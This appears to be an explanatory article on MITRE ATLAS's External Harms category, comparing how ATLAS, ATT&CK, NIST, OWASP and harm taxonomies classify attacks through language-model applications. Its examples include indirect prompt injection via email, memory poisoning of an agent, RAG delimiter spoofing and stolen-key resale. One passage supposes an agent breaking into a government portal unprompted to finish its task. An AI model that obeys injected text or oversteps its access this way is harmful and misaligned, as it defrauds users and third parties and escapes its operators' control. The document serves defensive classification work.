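# How attackers use a victim's AI system to harm others: the MITRE ATLAS "External Harms" category applied to language-model applications

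## What it means to turn an AI system against people outside it

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the ways attackers target AI systems, and MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains it. Its External Harms category covers attackers who use somebody else's AI system to cause harm outside that system. Suppose a company's AI assistant reads staff email to answer questions, and an attacker sends an email containing instructions for the assistant. When an employee asks for a supplier's bank details, the assistant gives the attacker's account number, and the employee pays an invoice into it. The company loses the money even though the assistant keeps working as before.

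The case is close to one that researchers from the security company Zenity staged against Microsoft's Copilot (Fortune, 2024), and it fits MITRE's definition well. In MITRE's *External Harms* entry, attackers "abuse their access to a victim system and use its resources or capabilities" to achieve their goals by causing harm outside that system. The harm may fall on the organisation (through lost money or a damaged reputation, for example), its users or the general public. "External" therefore means outside the system, not outside the company that runs it. The victim system here is the AI application that the attacker has compromised or manipulated, including its model, data, tools, credentials and computing power. Attacks that only damage the system itself, such as knocking the assistant offline, fall under other ATLAS entries.

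### The parts an attacker can use

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open an inbox or send a message on its own, so developers build an application around it. Most of what interests an attacker is in that application.

The developer first writes a system prompt, which is standing text about the model's role and limits that goes into every conversation. Many applications also search a store of documents, such as company email or shared files, and paste the most relevant passages into the model's input before it answers. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Some applications also keep a memory of notes that carry over from one session to the next. An agent is a language model that can act through tools, which are functions for tasks such as sending email or running a command on a computer. The tools need credentials, the passwords and keys that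 let the application into other services. Every call to the model uses computing time that somebody has to pay for, either on the organisation's own machines or through a metered account with a provider.

MITRE (2026) investigated how several of these parts fail in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks across its user's applications without continuous human oversight. OpenClaw stored text from web pages, commands from the user and output from third-party add-ons in the same memory and the same form, with no trust levels or expiry dates. A line from a hostile web page could therefore influence an action much later, just as a command from the user could. The agent needed no approval to delete files or send data out. In January 2026 a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces open to the public internet. The researcher read the credentials for connected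 services from a configuration file, then used the ordinary chat window to get the agent to run commands with full administrative rights inside its container (the isolated environment it ran in).

OpenClaw is unusually permissive, so these findings are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how the average corporate chatbot behaves. But the system prompt and the document store are also attractive targets in much more restricted products. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes attackers who first work out which special characters an application uses to separate retrieved documents from the user's question. They can then write a passage that the model will treat as a separate document, with a false title or source.

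### Prompt injection

Most of these attacks depend on prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, defines it more broadly as any prompt that changes the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. Prompt injection works because the model receives everything, including the system prompt, the user's question and any retrieved email, as one stretch of text. Developers can label the pieces, but nothing forces the model to treat a sentence in the email only as information.

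In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application, as the OpenClaw researcher did once the exposed interface was open. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in something the model will read, such as a document, web page or email, and waits for an innocent user to make a request that makes the model read it. According to SC Media, OWASP's 2023 account of prompt injection was fairly narrow and closely tied to "jailbreaks", in which users persuade a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, while the 2025 version is broader and separates the direct and indirect forms more clearly.

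An operator can close the account of a person who jailbreaks a chatbot, but in an indirect attack the attacker may never have had an account, and the user is often the one harmed. The user may not see anything odd, since a model can read text that a person would miss because it is in a tiny font or the same colour as the page. TechTarget reported that in the Zenity researchers' demonstration, the victim did not have to open the hostile email, because Copilot pulled in emails by default.

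An injection can also outlast the conversation in which it arrives. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer built a web page whose hidden text got the OpenClaw agent to run a script. According to MITRE, the script added instructions to the agent's future system prompts, and after that the researchers could send the agent new commands from a remote server.

### Three routes from access to harm

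Once attackers have some control over an application, they can do harm outside it by using its resources or authority, or by exploiting people's trust in its output.

Spending the victim's resources is the simplest route and may need no prompt injection. Somebody with a stolen key, or an unguarded connection to a paid model, can run the model for their own purposes and leave the owner with the bill. They can also use its output against strangers, for instance by having it write fraudulent messages that investigators will trace to the wrong account. A newsletter post, *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, relays a report from the monitoring firm GreyNoise about two internet addresses that began probing for such openings on 28 December 2025. In eleven days they opened 80,469 sessions, trying the names of more than 73 models in search of misconfigured servers that would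 pass requests on to commercial services. One of the test questions was how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", a quick way to tell a strong, expensive model from a weak one. The scans are good evidence of intent, but they don't show that anyone got in or ran up a bill.

An attacker who uses the system's authority gets the application to do something that it is allowed to do and the attacker is not, such as reading a private file or sending an email from a real employee's address. The application's permissions limit what the attacker can do this way. An attacker can do very little with a chatbot that can only look up opening hours, however easy it is to manipulate, but a great deal with an agent that has access to files, email and a command line.

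When attackers exploit trust, the application produces something false or malicious, and a person acts on it because it came from a tool they rely on. Attackers can strengthen the effect by tampering with the signs that an answer is reliable. Zenity Labs lists three ways to do this with citations: give the wrong one, invent one, or give a genuine one for data it does not support. In the bank-details case, the employee could move money but the assistant could not, so taking payment tools away from the assistant would have made no difference. It therefore helps to separate the trust route from the authority route, even though both often begin with the same hostile email.

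Real attacks can combine these routes. An agent that sends a fake invoice from an employee's mailbox uses its authority to send the message and the recipient's trust to get the invoice paid. MITRE's wording, "resources or capabilities", covers all three routes, but only the first is explicit. "Capabilities" has to cover both what the system is allowed to do and what people will believe because it comes from the system.

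### The confused deputy

The authority route is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an episode at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also saved usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and named it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

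The customer had no right to touch that file, and the compiler did nothing its code forbade. Hardy explained that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the customer and the operators, and had no way to keep them apart. He considered the obvious fixes and found problems with each. Banning writes to that directory would have blocked legitimate requests. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to update the check for every new one. Tymshare then added a way for a program to state which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two.

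Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write the output. A customer without rights to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from Semgrep, a company that sells code-security tools, applies the idea to AI agents and predicts enormous numbers of confusable deputies. The comparison is fair, because an agent that reads a stranger's email while logged in as an employee also serves two parties with one set of permissions. If anything, the agent's position is worse than the compiler's. Hardy's compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could in principle attach the right permission to each. A language model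 processes the employee's request and the stranger's instructions in the same computation and produces a single decision to call a tool, so it has no separate parts to which a programmer could attach permissions. Capabilities also wouldn't protect an employee who reads a false account number and pays it, because the permission to pay belongs to the employee.

### How the catalogue works

ATLAS takes its structure from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how attackers behave on ordinary computer networks. In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, with contributions from 11 organisations including IBM and NVIDIA, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a table of attacks on machine-learning systems. They laid it out like ATT&CK so that security analysts would not have to learn a new framework, according to Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020).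 Of 28 businesses that Microsoft surveyed, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. A separate catalogue also made technical sense because an ordinary software flaw belongs to a particular product, while MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* traces attacks on machine learning to inherent limits of the algorithms.

The matrix became ATLAS in June 2021, when MITRE (2021) launched a website with 30 techniques, 13 case studies and 16 tactics, 14 of which came from ATT&CK. In the July 2026 data of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), 14 of the 16 tactics still refer to an ATT&CK counterpart. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, cover gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it.

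A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack. Initial Access, for example, means getting into the AI system, and Persistence means keeping a foothold there. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of it. A mitigation is a security concept or a class of technology that can stop a technique from succeeding. In the case of OpenClaw's undiscriminating memory, the tactic is Persistence, the technique is AI Agent Context Poisoning (planting text that will shape the agent's later behaviour), and the sub-technique is Memory. MITRE's mitigations include hardening the memory and narrowing the agent's permissions.

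Each case study breaks a whole attack down into the techniques the attacker used. Some case studies are incidents, with a real attacker, and others are exercises, in which researchers attacked a system to see whether they could. MITRE (2023) cites an incident in which an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial-recognition system led to losses of over $77 million. The Copilot case is an exercise. Summaries can obscure this distinction. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, counts 68 "real-world case studies" in the catalogue in *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, but MITRE has always drawn on staged demonstrations as well as real attacks.

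The catalogue changes quickly. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter reported in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the latest phase of joint work with companies had added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS was moving to monthly releases. They also described a new filter that sorts techniques by maturity, a grade MITRE had introduced in September 2025.

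MITRE's *Updates* (2025) page defines maturity as "the level of evidence behind the technique's use" and sets three grades. A technique is feasible if someone has shown it works "in a research or academic setting". It is demonstrated if it has proved effective in "a red team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system" (a red team attacks a system to test it). It is realized if "a threat actor in a real-world incident" has used it against an AI-enabled system.

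The grades are useful but coarse. They reflect the best evidence that a technique has worked somewhere, so one incident is enough for the top grade. They don't measure how often attackers use the technique or how much damage they do with it. They also apply to the technique in general, not to the product under discussion. In the OpenClaw investigation, MITRE graded the theft of data through an agent's tools as "realized" and the destruction of data through those tools as "demonstrated". It also drew on evidence from other systems, so the "realized" grade does not mean that criminals had stolen data from OpenClaw users this way.

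PromptRiskDB's *External Harms* page, a third-party copy of the ATLAS entry, lists it under the tactic Impact with the grade "realized". The tax-authority fraud would be enough to justify that grade, and it involved no language model, so the grade alone doesn't show that attackers have caused external harms through one.

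## How MITRE defines external harm and divides it

MITRE defines External Harms as harms outside a victim system that an attacker causes by abusing access to that system and using its resources or capabilities to further their own goals. A criminal who writes scam emails with a model on his own laptop falls outside the definition because there is no victim system.

The condition about goals is harder to apply. Someone who steals a key to a paid model wants the model's output, and the owner's bill is a side effect. MITRE probably means to include harm that only accompanies the attacker's success, because its sub-technique for financial harm covers losses from theft. A strict reading of "further their goals by causing harms" would require the attacker to need the harm, which would exclude this theft.

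### From "misuse" to "harms"

MITRE created this entry on 27 October 2022, while the oldest entries in ATLAS date from May 2021. The entry was still called "System Misuse for External Effect" in August 2023, according to Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and MITRE later renamed it. They noted that the other techniques under Impact mostly affected the machine-learning system itself, for example by evading a model or making its service unavailable.

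They also thought the entry might be too general for developers of the most advanced models, who need to anticipate how people could use a model for disinformation, hacking or biological weapons. They proposed two catalogues, the first of which, "Effect on model", would cover ways of manipulating a model, such as getting past its safeguards. The second, "Effect on world", would cover ways of using a model against other people and systems, whether the attacker had manipulated it or its safeguards were already weak. They wanted to organise the second catalogue by what attackers do, so a hacking campaign, for example, would be divided into techniques such as sending targeted scam emails in bulk or using autonomous agents to find and exploit weaknesses.

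MITRE instead divided the category by the kind of harm that results. On 25 October 2023, less than two weeks after that report came out, it created sub-techniques for financial, reputational, societal and user harm. It probably renamed the category at the same time. The renaming matters because the title now describes a result, harm, instead of an attacker's action, misuse. MITRE also created its entries for prompt injection and for calling an agent's tools that day, and on 6 November MITRE (2023) announced that it had worked with Microsoft to add a focus on generative AI to the catalogue.

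MITRE created the remaining sub-technique, AI Intellectual Property Theft, on 13 May 2021, seventeen months before its parent, so MITRE evidently wrote it as an independent entry and moved it later. In a 2024 copy of the catalogue kept by CIRCL, a computer-incident response centre in Luxembourg, it is still called "ML Intellectual Property Theft", where ML stands for machine learning.

The definition's wording in the July 2026 release is identical to a 2025 copy in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences. The entry was last modified on 27 May 2026, as were most of the other techniques, probably because MITRE added a list of relevant platforms to each one. External Harms lists all four: predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI and ordinary enterprise systems. Since the 2025 copy, MITRE has also added many new techniques for attacks on agents. ATLAS is therefore much more specific about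 how attackers reach a harmful result, but it describes the results in the same general terms as before.

### The five sub-techniques

Financial Harm is the loss of money, property or other assets through theft, fraud or forgery, or through pressure to pay the attacker. The tax-authority fraud, in which attackers fooled a facial-recognition system, is a clear example. Pressure to pay also includes extortion. For instance, an attacker might get an agent to copy confidential files and then demand money to keep them private.

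Reputational Harm is a loss of public trust in an organisation. MITRE's entry lists two examples, scandals and false impersonations. A well-known scandal involved Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users fed it abusive messages, and it began posting abuse itself. The attackers took no money, but they embarrassed Microsoft, which withdrew Tay within a day.

MITRE's *Societal Harm* entry covers harmful outcomes for the general public or for vulnerable groups, and its only example is exposing children to vulgar content. An attacker could cause this by planting instructions in a web page that a homework assistant reads. MITRE does not specify how many people a harm must reach to count as societal.

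MITRE's *User Harm* entry has the broadest definition. It covers "a variety of harm types including financial and reputational", as long as individual victims feel the harm or the attacker targets individuals. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email gets an assistant to forward an employee's medical correspondence to a stranger. An analyst would probably file this case under User Harm, because no sub-technique deals specifically with privacy.

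AI Intellectual Property Theft is the only one of the five that begins with an action. In MITRE's entry, attackers copy AI artifacts out of a system and so cause the owner economic harm. Elsewhere in ATLAS, MITRE uses "AI artifacts" for things such as training data, model parameters and the software that runs a model. Training data is expensive to collect and label, and someone who steals a model that its owner rents out can use it without paying. Attackers can also steal a model without copying its files through model extraction, in which they send the model many queries and train a substitute on the answers.

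This sub-technique fits poorly under its parent. In most external harms, the attacker uses the system to get at something else, such as a company's bank account, but someone who steals a model wants the system itself. The theft counts as external only because the owner bears the economic loss.

### One fraud, several labels

In the earlier example, an assistant gives an employee the attacker's account number in place of a supplier's. Suppose the employee wires $40,000 to that account, the supplier goes unpaid, and the company withholds the employee's bonus. The table shows how each sub-technique applies to this fraud.

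| Sub-technique | Who suffers | What they lose | Does the wire fraud fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Harm | Anyone | Money, property or other assets | Yes. The company has paid a thief. |
| Reputational Harm | Organisations | Public trust | Yes, if customers or suppliers hear of it and trust the company less. |
| User Harm | Individuals | Anything, including money and reputation | Arguably. The employee was using the assistant and has lost a bonus. |
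| Societal Harm | The public or a vulnerable group | Anything | No, although a similar fraud against pensioners through a bank's public chatbot could. |
| AI Intellectual Property Theft | The owner of the model or data | Models, training data and income from them | No. |

The categories overlap because MITRE defines Financial and Reputational Harm mainly by what is lost, but User and Societal Harm by who loses it. Every loss has both a kind and a victim, so a case can easily fall under one label of each type. If the company is a single self-employed trader, the organisation and the individual are the same, and the same $40,000 loss is both Financial Harm and User Harm.

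Overlap matters little when an analyst writes up one attack, because an ATLAS case study can list several techniques, but it does affect counting. Two careful analysts could label the same fraud differently. If an analyst recorded the theft of people's savings only under User Harm, a count of cases under Financial Harm would miss those victims. Recording the victim and the type of loss in separate fields would avoid this. The wire fraud would then have one entry for the company's money, another for the employee's bonus and perhaps a third for the supplier's late payment.

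The supplier is hard to classify because it neither operates nor uses the assistant, and one unpaid firm is not the general public. A stranger who receives a scam message from a hijacked corporate agent is hard to classify for the same reasons. The title "User Harm" doesn't fit the stranger, but the definition refers to "individual victims of the attack", which is wide enough to include them. A third-party company can come under Financial Harm, since that definition does not restrict who loses the money. Analysts can therefore classify most outsiders, but only by reading the definitions generously and giving little weight to the titles.

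Counting the operating organisation as external to its own system causes a different problem. Almost any successful attack harms the operator somehow, if only by taking up staff time, so on a loose reading nearly all of them would count as external harms. MITRE's wording prevents this by requiring the attacker to use the system's resources or capabilities, and by limiting Financial Harm to theft, fraud, forgery or pressure to pay. Sales that a shop loses while its chatbot is offline would not qualify, and neither would the overtime its engineers work to repair it.

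### The rest of the Impact tactic

ATLAS places External Harms under Impact, the tactic that covers what attackers do to achieve or conceal their final purpose. In MITRE's description of the tactic, the adversary wants to "manipulate, interrupt, erode confidence in, or destroy your AI systems and data". This wording appears in both version 5.1.0, from late 2025, and the July 2026 release.

Most of the neighbouring techniques fit that description well. Denial of AI Service means overloading a system so that others can't use it. Cost Harvesting means running up the victim's bill with useless or deliberately expensive queries. Eroding a model's integrity makes its output less reliable over time, and eroding a dataset's integrity corrupts the data so that people can no longer trust or use it. ATLAS also has an entry for flooding a system with junk data. In the version aimed at agents, the attacker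 generates so many trivial actions needing human approval that staff waste time reviewing them.

In all these cases the system works badly or costs too much to run. In the wire fraud the assistant works as usual and the money disappears from somewhere else, so "your AI systems and data" describes the damage poorly. MITRE describes it better later in the tactic's description, where it notes that business processes "can look fine" although attackers have altered them for their own benefit. For example, an accounts department might pay invoices on time but to the wrong person.

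The boundary with Cost Harvesting depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who sends a model pointless queries wants the owner to have a large bill. One who uses a stolen key to run the model for paying customers wants the output, and the owner gets a large bill anyway. The two could look much alike on an invoice, and an investigator would have to examine the queries to tell them apart. (ATT&CK has a separate technique, Resource Hijacking, for attackers who take over computing power.)

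Data destruction by an agent is another borderline case. MITRE's *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* entry, dated November 2025, covers attackers who get an agent to use a tool that can change or delete things. The targets may be files on particular systems or many files across a network. An agent with access to a customer's database could destroy data that belongs to someone else and is unrelated to the AI application. That attack would fit this entry, and it would also fit External Harms if the customer suffered and the attacker gained.

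A single attack can also do both kinds of damage. Tay's users harmed the system by corrupting what the chatbot had learned, and this embarrassed Microsoft. Even specialists can find it awkward to choose a label. For example, the *Impact (AML.TA0011)* page of the OpenClaw agent's published threat model lists an attacker running commands on a user's computer under Erode AI Model Integrity, although such commands need not affect the model.

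### Recording harm and detecting it

The best argument for a category this loose is that analysts need somewhere to record consequences. If a case study of the wire fraud ended at prompt injection, readers would learn how the attacker got control of the assistant's answer but not that $40,000 went missing, which a manager deciding whether to spend money on a defence would want to know. The entry has also lasted because it does not depend on any particular kind of AI. MITRE wrote it in 2022, before companies had connected many language models to email and payment systems, but analysts can still use it to describe attacks on those products.

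The objection is that External Harms names an outcome, which a security team can't watch for the way it watches for an action. In the wire fraud, a monitoring system could record three possible warnings: an outside email arriving, the assistant retrieving it, and an answer with an account number that differs from the one in the supplier file. The financial harm appears later, in a bank statement or a call from the supplier, when it is too late to prevent.

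MITRE's own aims for ATT&CK give this objection some force. Ee and colleagues explain that MITRE designed ATT&CK to describe attackers' behaviour in enough detail to connect it with defences, but generally enough to apply to many systems. But they also cite a 2020 survey of security professionals at 325 companies in the United States, Britain and Australia, in which 43% mentioned difficulty matching recorded events to ATT&CK's tactics and techniques. Entries that describe only a result are likely to be even harder to match.

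D3FEND offers only weak further support. It links attacks to defences through "artifacts", the files, messages and other digital objects that an attack touches, and MITRE has defined none for External Harms. But MITRE has also defined none for data destruction through an agent's tools, a technique that does describe an action. The entries may be blank only because nobody has filled them in yet.

The data-destruction technique is more useful as a model of what MITRE could write. It specifies the means as well as the harmful result, so a company can log every call to a deletion tool or require a person to approve it. MITRE could describe some external harms in the same way, such as an agent sending fraudulent messages from an employee's mailbox or an assistant substituting false payment details. That would bring ATLAS closer to the "effect on world" catalogue that Ee and colleagues proposed.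 Until then, the label works for recording the harm an attack caused, but anyone planning detection has to work from the techniques that come before it in a case study, such as prompt injection and tool invocation.

### Harm without an attacker

The definition also requires an adversary. Suppose a company's AI agent is collecting health statistics for an employee, is refused access to a government data portal, and breaks in to finish the job without being told to. The agent has harmed an outside organisation, but the breach would not be an external harm in MITRE's sense because no attacker was behind it.

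Any catalogue of attackers' behaviour has this limit. Ee and colleagues warned that such catalogues work poorly where no specific malicious actor causes the harm, and gave mass unemployment as an example. They also suggested, in a footnote, that agents acting autonomously could count as a subset of malicious actors. The portal breach would still fall outside External Harms. If the agent is the adversary, the portal is the victim system, and the category would require the agent to have used the portal to cause harm elsewhere. Breaching the portal to reach its data is an ordinary intrusion, except that software carried it out autonomously.

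The classification would be different if somebody had planted a web page telling the agent to attack the portal. The agent would then be the victim system, the attacker would have used its ability to break into websites, and the breach would clearly be an external harm. The intrusion and the data exposed would be the same for the government. To classify an incident like this, an investigator first has to find out whether anyone manipulated the agent, which may mean searching through everything it read beforehand.

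## How other security taxonomies classify the same harm

Security teams rarely work from ATLAS alone, and the other taxonomies they use classify external harms quite differently, as two attacks show. In the resale attack, a thief steals a company's key to a paid language model and sells access to strangers, and the company gets the bill. In the email fraud, an attacker hides instructions in a message that a company's customer-service assistant reads, and the assistant then emails customers from the company's real address, asking them to pay into the attacker's account.

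The resale and the email fraud are both external harms in ATLAS. The resale comes under Financial Harm, and the email fraud under Financial Harm, User Harm or both. MITRE has a case study of resold model access. PromptRiskDB's copy lists the last step, the cost to the victims, under the tactic Impact.

### ATT&CK and the attacker's behaviour

ATT&CK sorts attacks mainly by what the attacker does. *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), a note on the April release by the security company Positive Technologies, sums up this approach by saying that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper, "but the underlying actions remain the same".

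The resale fits most naturally under Resource Hijacking (T1496), a technique in ATT&CK's Impact tactic. It covers attackers who run their own resource-intensive work on a system they have taken over. MITRE divides the technique by whether the attacker uses computing power, network bandwidth, text messaging or a cloud service. In the text-messaging variant, a fraudster who earns money from texts to certain phone numbers makes the victim's system send many texts to those numbers.

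The cloud variant, Cloud Service Hijacking (T1496.004), dates from September 2024. MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2024) gives two main examples. One is LLMjacking, the resale attack, in which attackers use someone else's paid access to language models. The other is sending bulk spam and phishing messages through the victim's account with an email service. An assistant that sent thousands of fraudulent emails would therefore almost share a label with the stolen key, because in both cases the attacker makes heavy use of a service that the victim rents.

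The label barely covers harm to people outside the company, though. MITRE gives the type of impact as "availability", meaning the service may slow down or run out of quota, and also mentions the cost to the account holder. It mentions the people who receive the phishing emails only as part of the example. The technique also requires "resource-intensive tasks", so using an assistant to send three well-chosen emails to wealthy customers would not qualify, however much they lost.

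Financial Theft (T1657) fits the email fraud better. It covers taking money through extortion, social engineering or technical means, and MITRE's examples include business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect payments. Financial Theft describes an outcome almost as much as Financial Harm does in ATLAS, so ATT&CK does not sort purely by behaviour either. Another technique, Runtime Data Manipulation, covers attackers who change a system so that it shows a user false data, which fairly describes the earlier example of the assistant that gave an employee the wrong bank details.

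Until MITRE released version 20 on 13 October 2026, ATT&CK had no technique for the step that gave the attacker control of the assistant. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* lists Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) and Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) as new techniques under Execution, the tactic for getting malicious commands to run. 三村 (2026) reported for the Japanese site Security Measures Lab that the release also covers taking data out through AI agents. An analyst can now describe the whole email fraud within ATT&CK as indirect prompt injection followed by financial theft.

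Some AI-related entries in version 20 of ATT&CK describe attackers using AI as a tool, not attacks through a victim's AI system. MITRE added a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, and the matrix has a technique called Query Public AI Services under Reconnaissance, the stage at which attackers gather information. Counting the results of a search for "AI" in ATT&CK would therefore mix these attacks with attacks through a hijacked assistant.

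*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) sensibly recommends using ATLAS for the AI steps of an attack, such as planting text in a document store, and ATT&CK for the surrounding steps, such as abusing stolen credentials. The new techniques also make this division harder to apply, because prompt injection is now in both catalogues. A company that adds up its incidents across the two needs a rule for which entry to use, or it will count some of them twice.

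### NIST and the attacker's objective

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), puts much more weight on what the attacker wants. It distinguishes attacks that make a system unavailable, corrupt its output or extract private information. For generative AI it adds a fourth objective, misuse. NIST's summary lists misuse attacks for generative systems but not for predictive ones, such as a model that scores loan applications.

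NIST uses "misuse" in a narrower sense than ordinary speech, to mean getting around the restrictions an owner has placed on a model, for instance to make it write malware. This overlaps only partly with External Harms. The thief in the resale attack may use the model as its owner intended, but without paying for it. If the buyers then use prompts to get around the model's safety rules, that counts as misuse. The theft itself does not fit neatly into NIST's taxonomy, which is reasonable because the taxonomy covers attacks on machine learning, and password theft is not such an attack.

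The email fraud fits more easily. The attacker uses indirect prompt injection to make the assistant's output serve the wrong person, which violates integrity. But the classification would be the same if the assistant had sent customers a rude joke. It describes what happened to the system, so an analyst would have to record the stolen money somewhere else.

The 2025 edition also introduced an index with an identifier for each attack. Vassilev, in a presentation on the new edition, explained that the index would let people refer to particular attacks and help companies build products that check compliance. In November 2026, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026) published a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102. NIST (2026) describes it as focused on attacks on agents, with a separate index for them, and is taking comments until 18 December. (The draft calls AI "SI", for "Super Intelligence".)

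An index of attacks on agents should label the email fraud more precisely than "integrity", but it probably won't add much about the customers. The draft still classifies attacks by type of machine learning, life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, none of which identifies who lost money.

### OWASP and the developer's mistake

OWASP's list for language-model applications covers weaknesses, so an entry can apply to a product that nobody has attacked. The third edition came out on 4 August 2026. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that prompt injection stayed in first place and that two entries relevant to external harm rose sharply.

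Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third in OWASP's ranking. The term describes an application that can take damaging actions when the model's output is wrong or manipulated, which OWASP attributes to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The email fraud involves both this weakness and prompt injection. In a similar scenario from an older edition of OWASP's *LLM01*, an attacker injects instructions that make a support chatbot search private data and exploit a flaw in its email-sending function. Even if the injection still worked, the developer could have prevented much of the damage by letting the assistant draft messages but not send them.

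Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth to sixth. An application has this weakness if it lets people run the model without adequate limits. The resale attack belongs in this category, but OWASP's advice only partly addresses it. OWASP recommends limiting how many requests one source can make in a given time, which would cap the bill but would not stop somebody from stealing the key, and a thief who sold a little access each day could stay under the limit.

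OWASP also puts stealing a model by copying its behaviour under Unbounded Consumption. ATLAS classifies this as AI Intellectual Property Theft, a different sub-technique from Financial Harm. Both groupings are reasonable, since the large bill and the copied model are one problem for a developer, because the same missing limit allows both, but two different losses for the owner.

The false bank details from the earlier example are harder to classify. The Misinformation category, which rose from ninth to seventh, fits the result because it covers credible but wrong output that influences somebody's decision. But the causes Coker reports, such as invented facts, ambiguous prompts and biased data, don't involve an attacker. To record the fraud fully, an analyst would also have to use Prompt Injection.

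OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025. Its Agent Goal Hijack entry covers an attacker changing an agent's goal, and Tool Misuse and Exploitation covers an agent using legitimate tools harmfully, so the email fraud fits both. The Human-Agent Trust Exploitation entry fits the false bank details much better than Misinformation does. The resale attack has no obvious place in this list because reselling access to a model with a stolen key doesn't require an agent.

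### Harm taxonomies and the injured party

Academic and policy researchers have also built taxonomies that start from the harm. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) define AI harm by four elements: someone who was harmed, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. This definition does not require an attacker, so it would include the agent that broke into a government portal unprompted.

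In the email fraud, every customer who paid was harmed, and perhaps the company was too. The resale is a less clear case. The company certainly lost money, but the model did nothing unusual and the direct cause was a stolen key, so a strict analyst could classify it as an ordinary theft that happened to involve AI.

Some harm taxonomies are not organised around the victim. *LLM Harms* (2025) has one group for misuse and malicious applications and others for harms that arise at other points in a model's development and use. Both attacks would probably go into the misuse group, so a reader would learn that someone had acted maliciously but not whether the harm fell on a company or its customers.

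Incident-recording schemes can capture both the attacker's action and the resulting harm. VERIS, a vocabulary for describing security incidents, has separate fields for the action, the victim and the impact. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1496.004 Cloud Service Hijacking Mappings* links ATT&CK's cloud service hijacking technique to the VERIS action "Hijack", which means taking control of something and stealing its functions. An analyst can record that action and enter the customers' losses in another field.

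### The two attacks side by side

The table gives the most natural label in each scheme. Several are judgement calls, and another careful analyst might choose differently.

| Scheme | Mainly sorts by | Resold model access | Fraudulent email to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, External Harms | Resulting harm | Financial Harm | Financial Harm, User Harm |
| ATT&CK v20 | Attacker's behaviour | Cloud Service Hijacking | Indirect Prompt Injection, then Financial Theft |
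| NIST AI 100-2 | Attacker's objective | No good fit, unless buyers evade the model's restrictions | Integrity violation |
| OWASP, language-model applications | Weakness | Unbounded Consumption | Prompt Injection, Excessive Agency |
| OWASP, agents | Weakness or threat specific to agents | No good fit | Agent Goal Hijack, Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
| Hoffmann and Frase | Injured party and harm | The company's loss, if the link to the model's behaviour is direct enough | Each customer's loss |

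The second column explains most of the apparent disagreement. "Excessive Agency" and "Financial Theft" can both describe the same fraud. A good incident report would include both, because the first is useful to the developer who has to fix the assistant and the second to the investigator tracing the money.

ATLAS is unusual in organising its entries by two different principles. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) classes it as an "adversary-oriented" source, one that describes how attackers operate. That description fits most of the catalogue, including its prompt-injection entries, but External Harms is organised by damage. An analyst who maps ATLAS to a list of weaknesses will therefore find close matches for most techniques but poor ones for External Harms. For example, "Financial Harm" could result from almost any entry in OWASP's list.

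### What published mappings found missing

Several researchers have compared ATLAS with other schemes, mostly to find attacks that one of them lacks. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) matched its own list of attacks against both ATLAS and NIST's 2025 taxonomy. Five had no counterpart in ATLAS:

- attribute inference, or working out private facts about people in the training data
- property inference, or working out general features of that data
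- prompt stealing, or recovering the prompt that somebody else wrote
- adversarial fine-tuning, or giving a model harmful further training
- Rowhammer, a hardware attack that changes stored data by repeatedly reading nearby memory.

NIST's taxonomy lacked only adversarial fine-tuning. The five attacks missing from ATLAS all target a model or the machine it runs on, so adding them would not make External Harms more precise. MITRE has also revised ATLAS heavily since that comparison.

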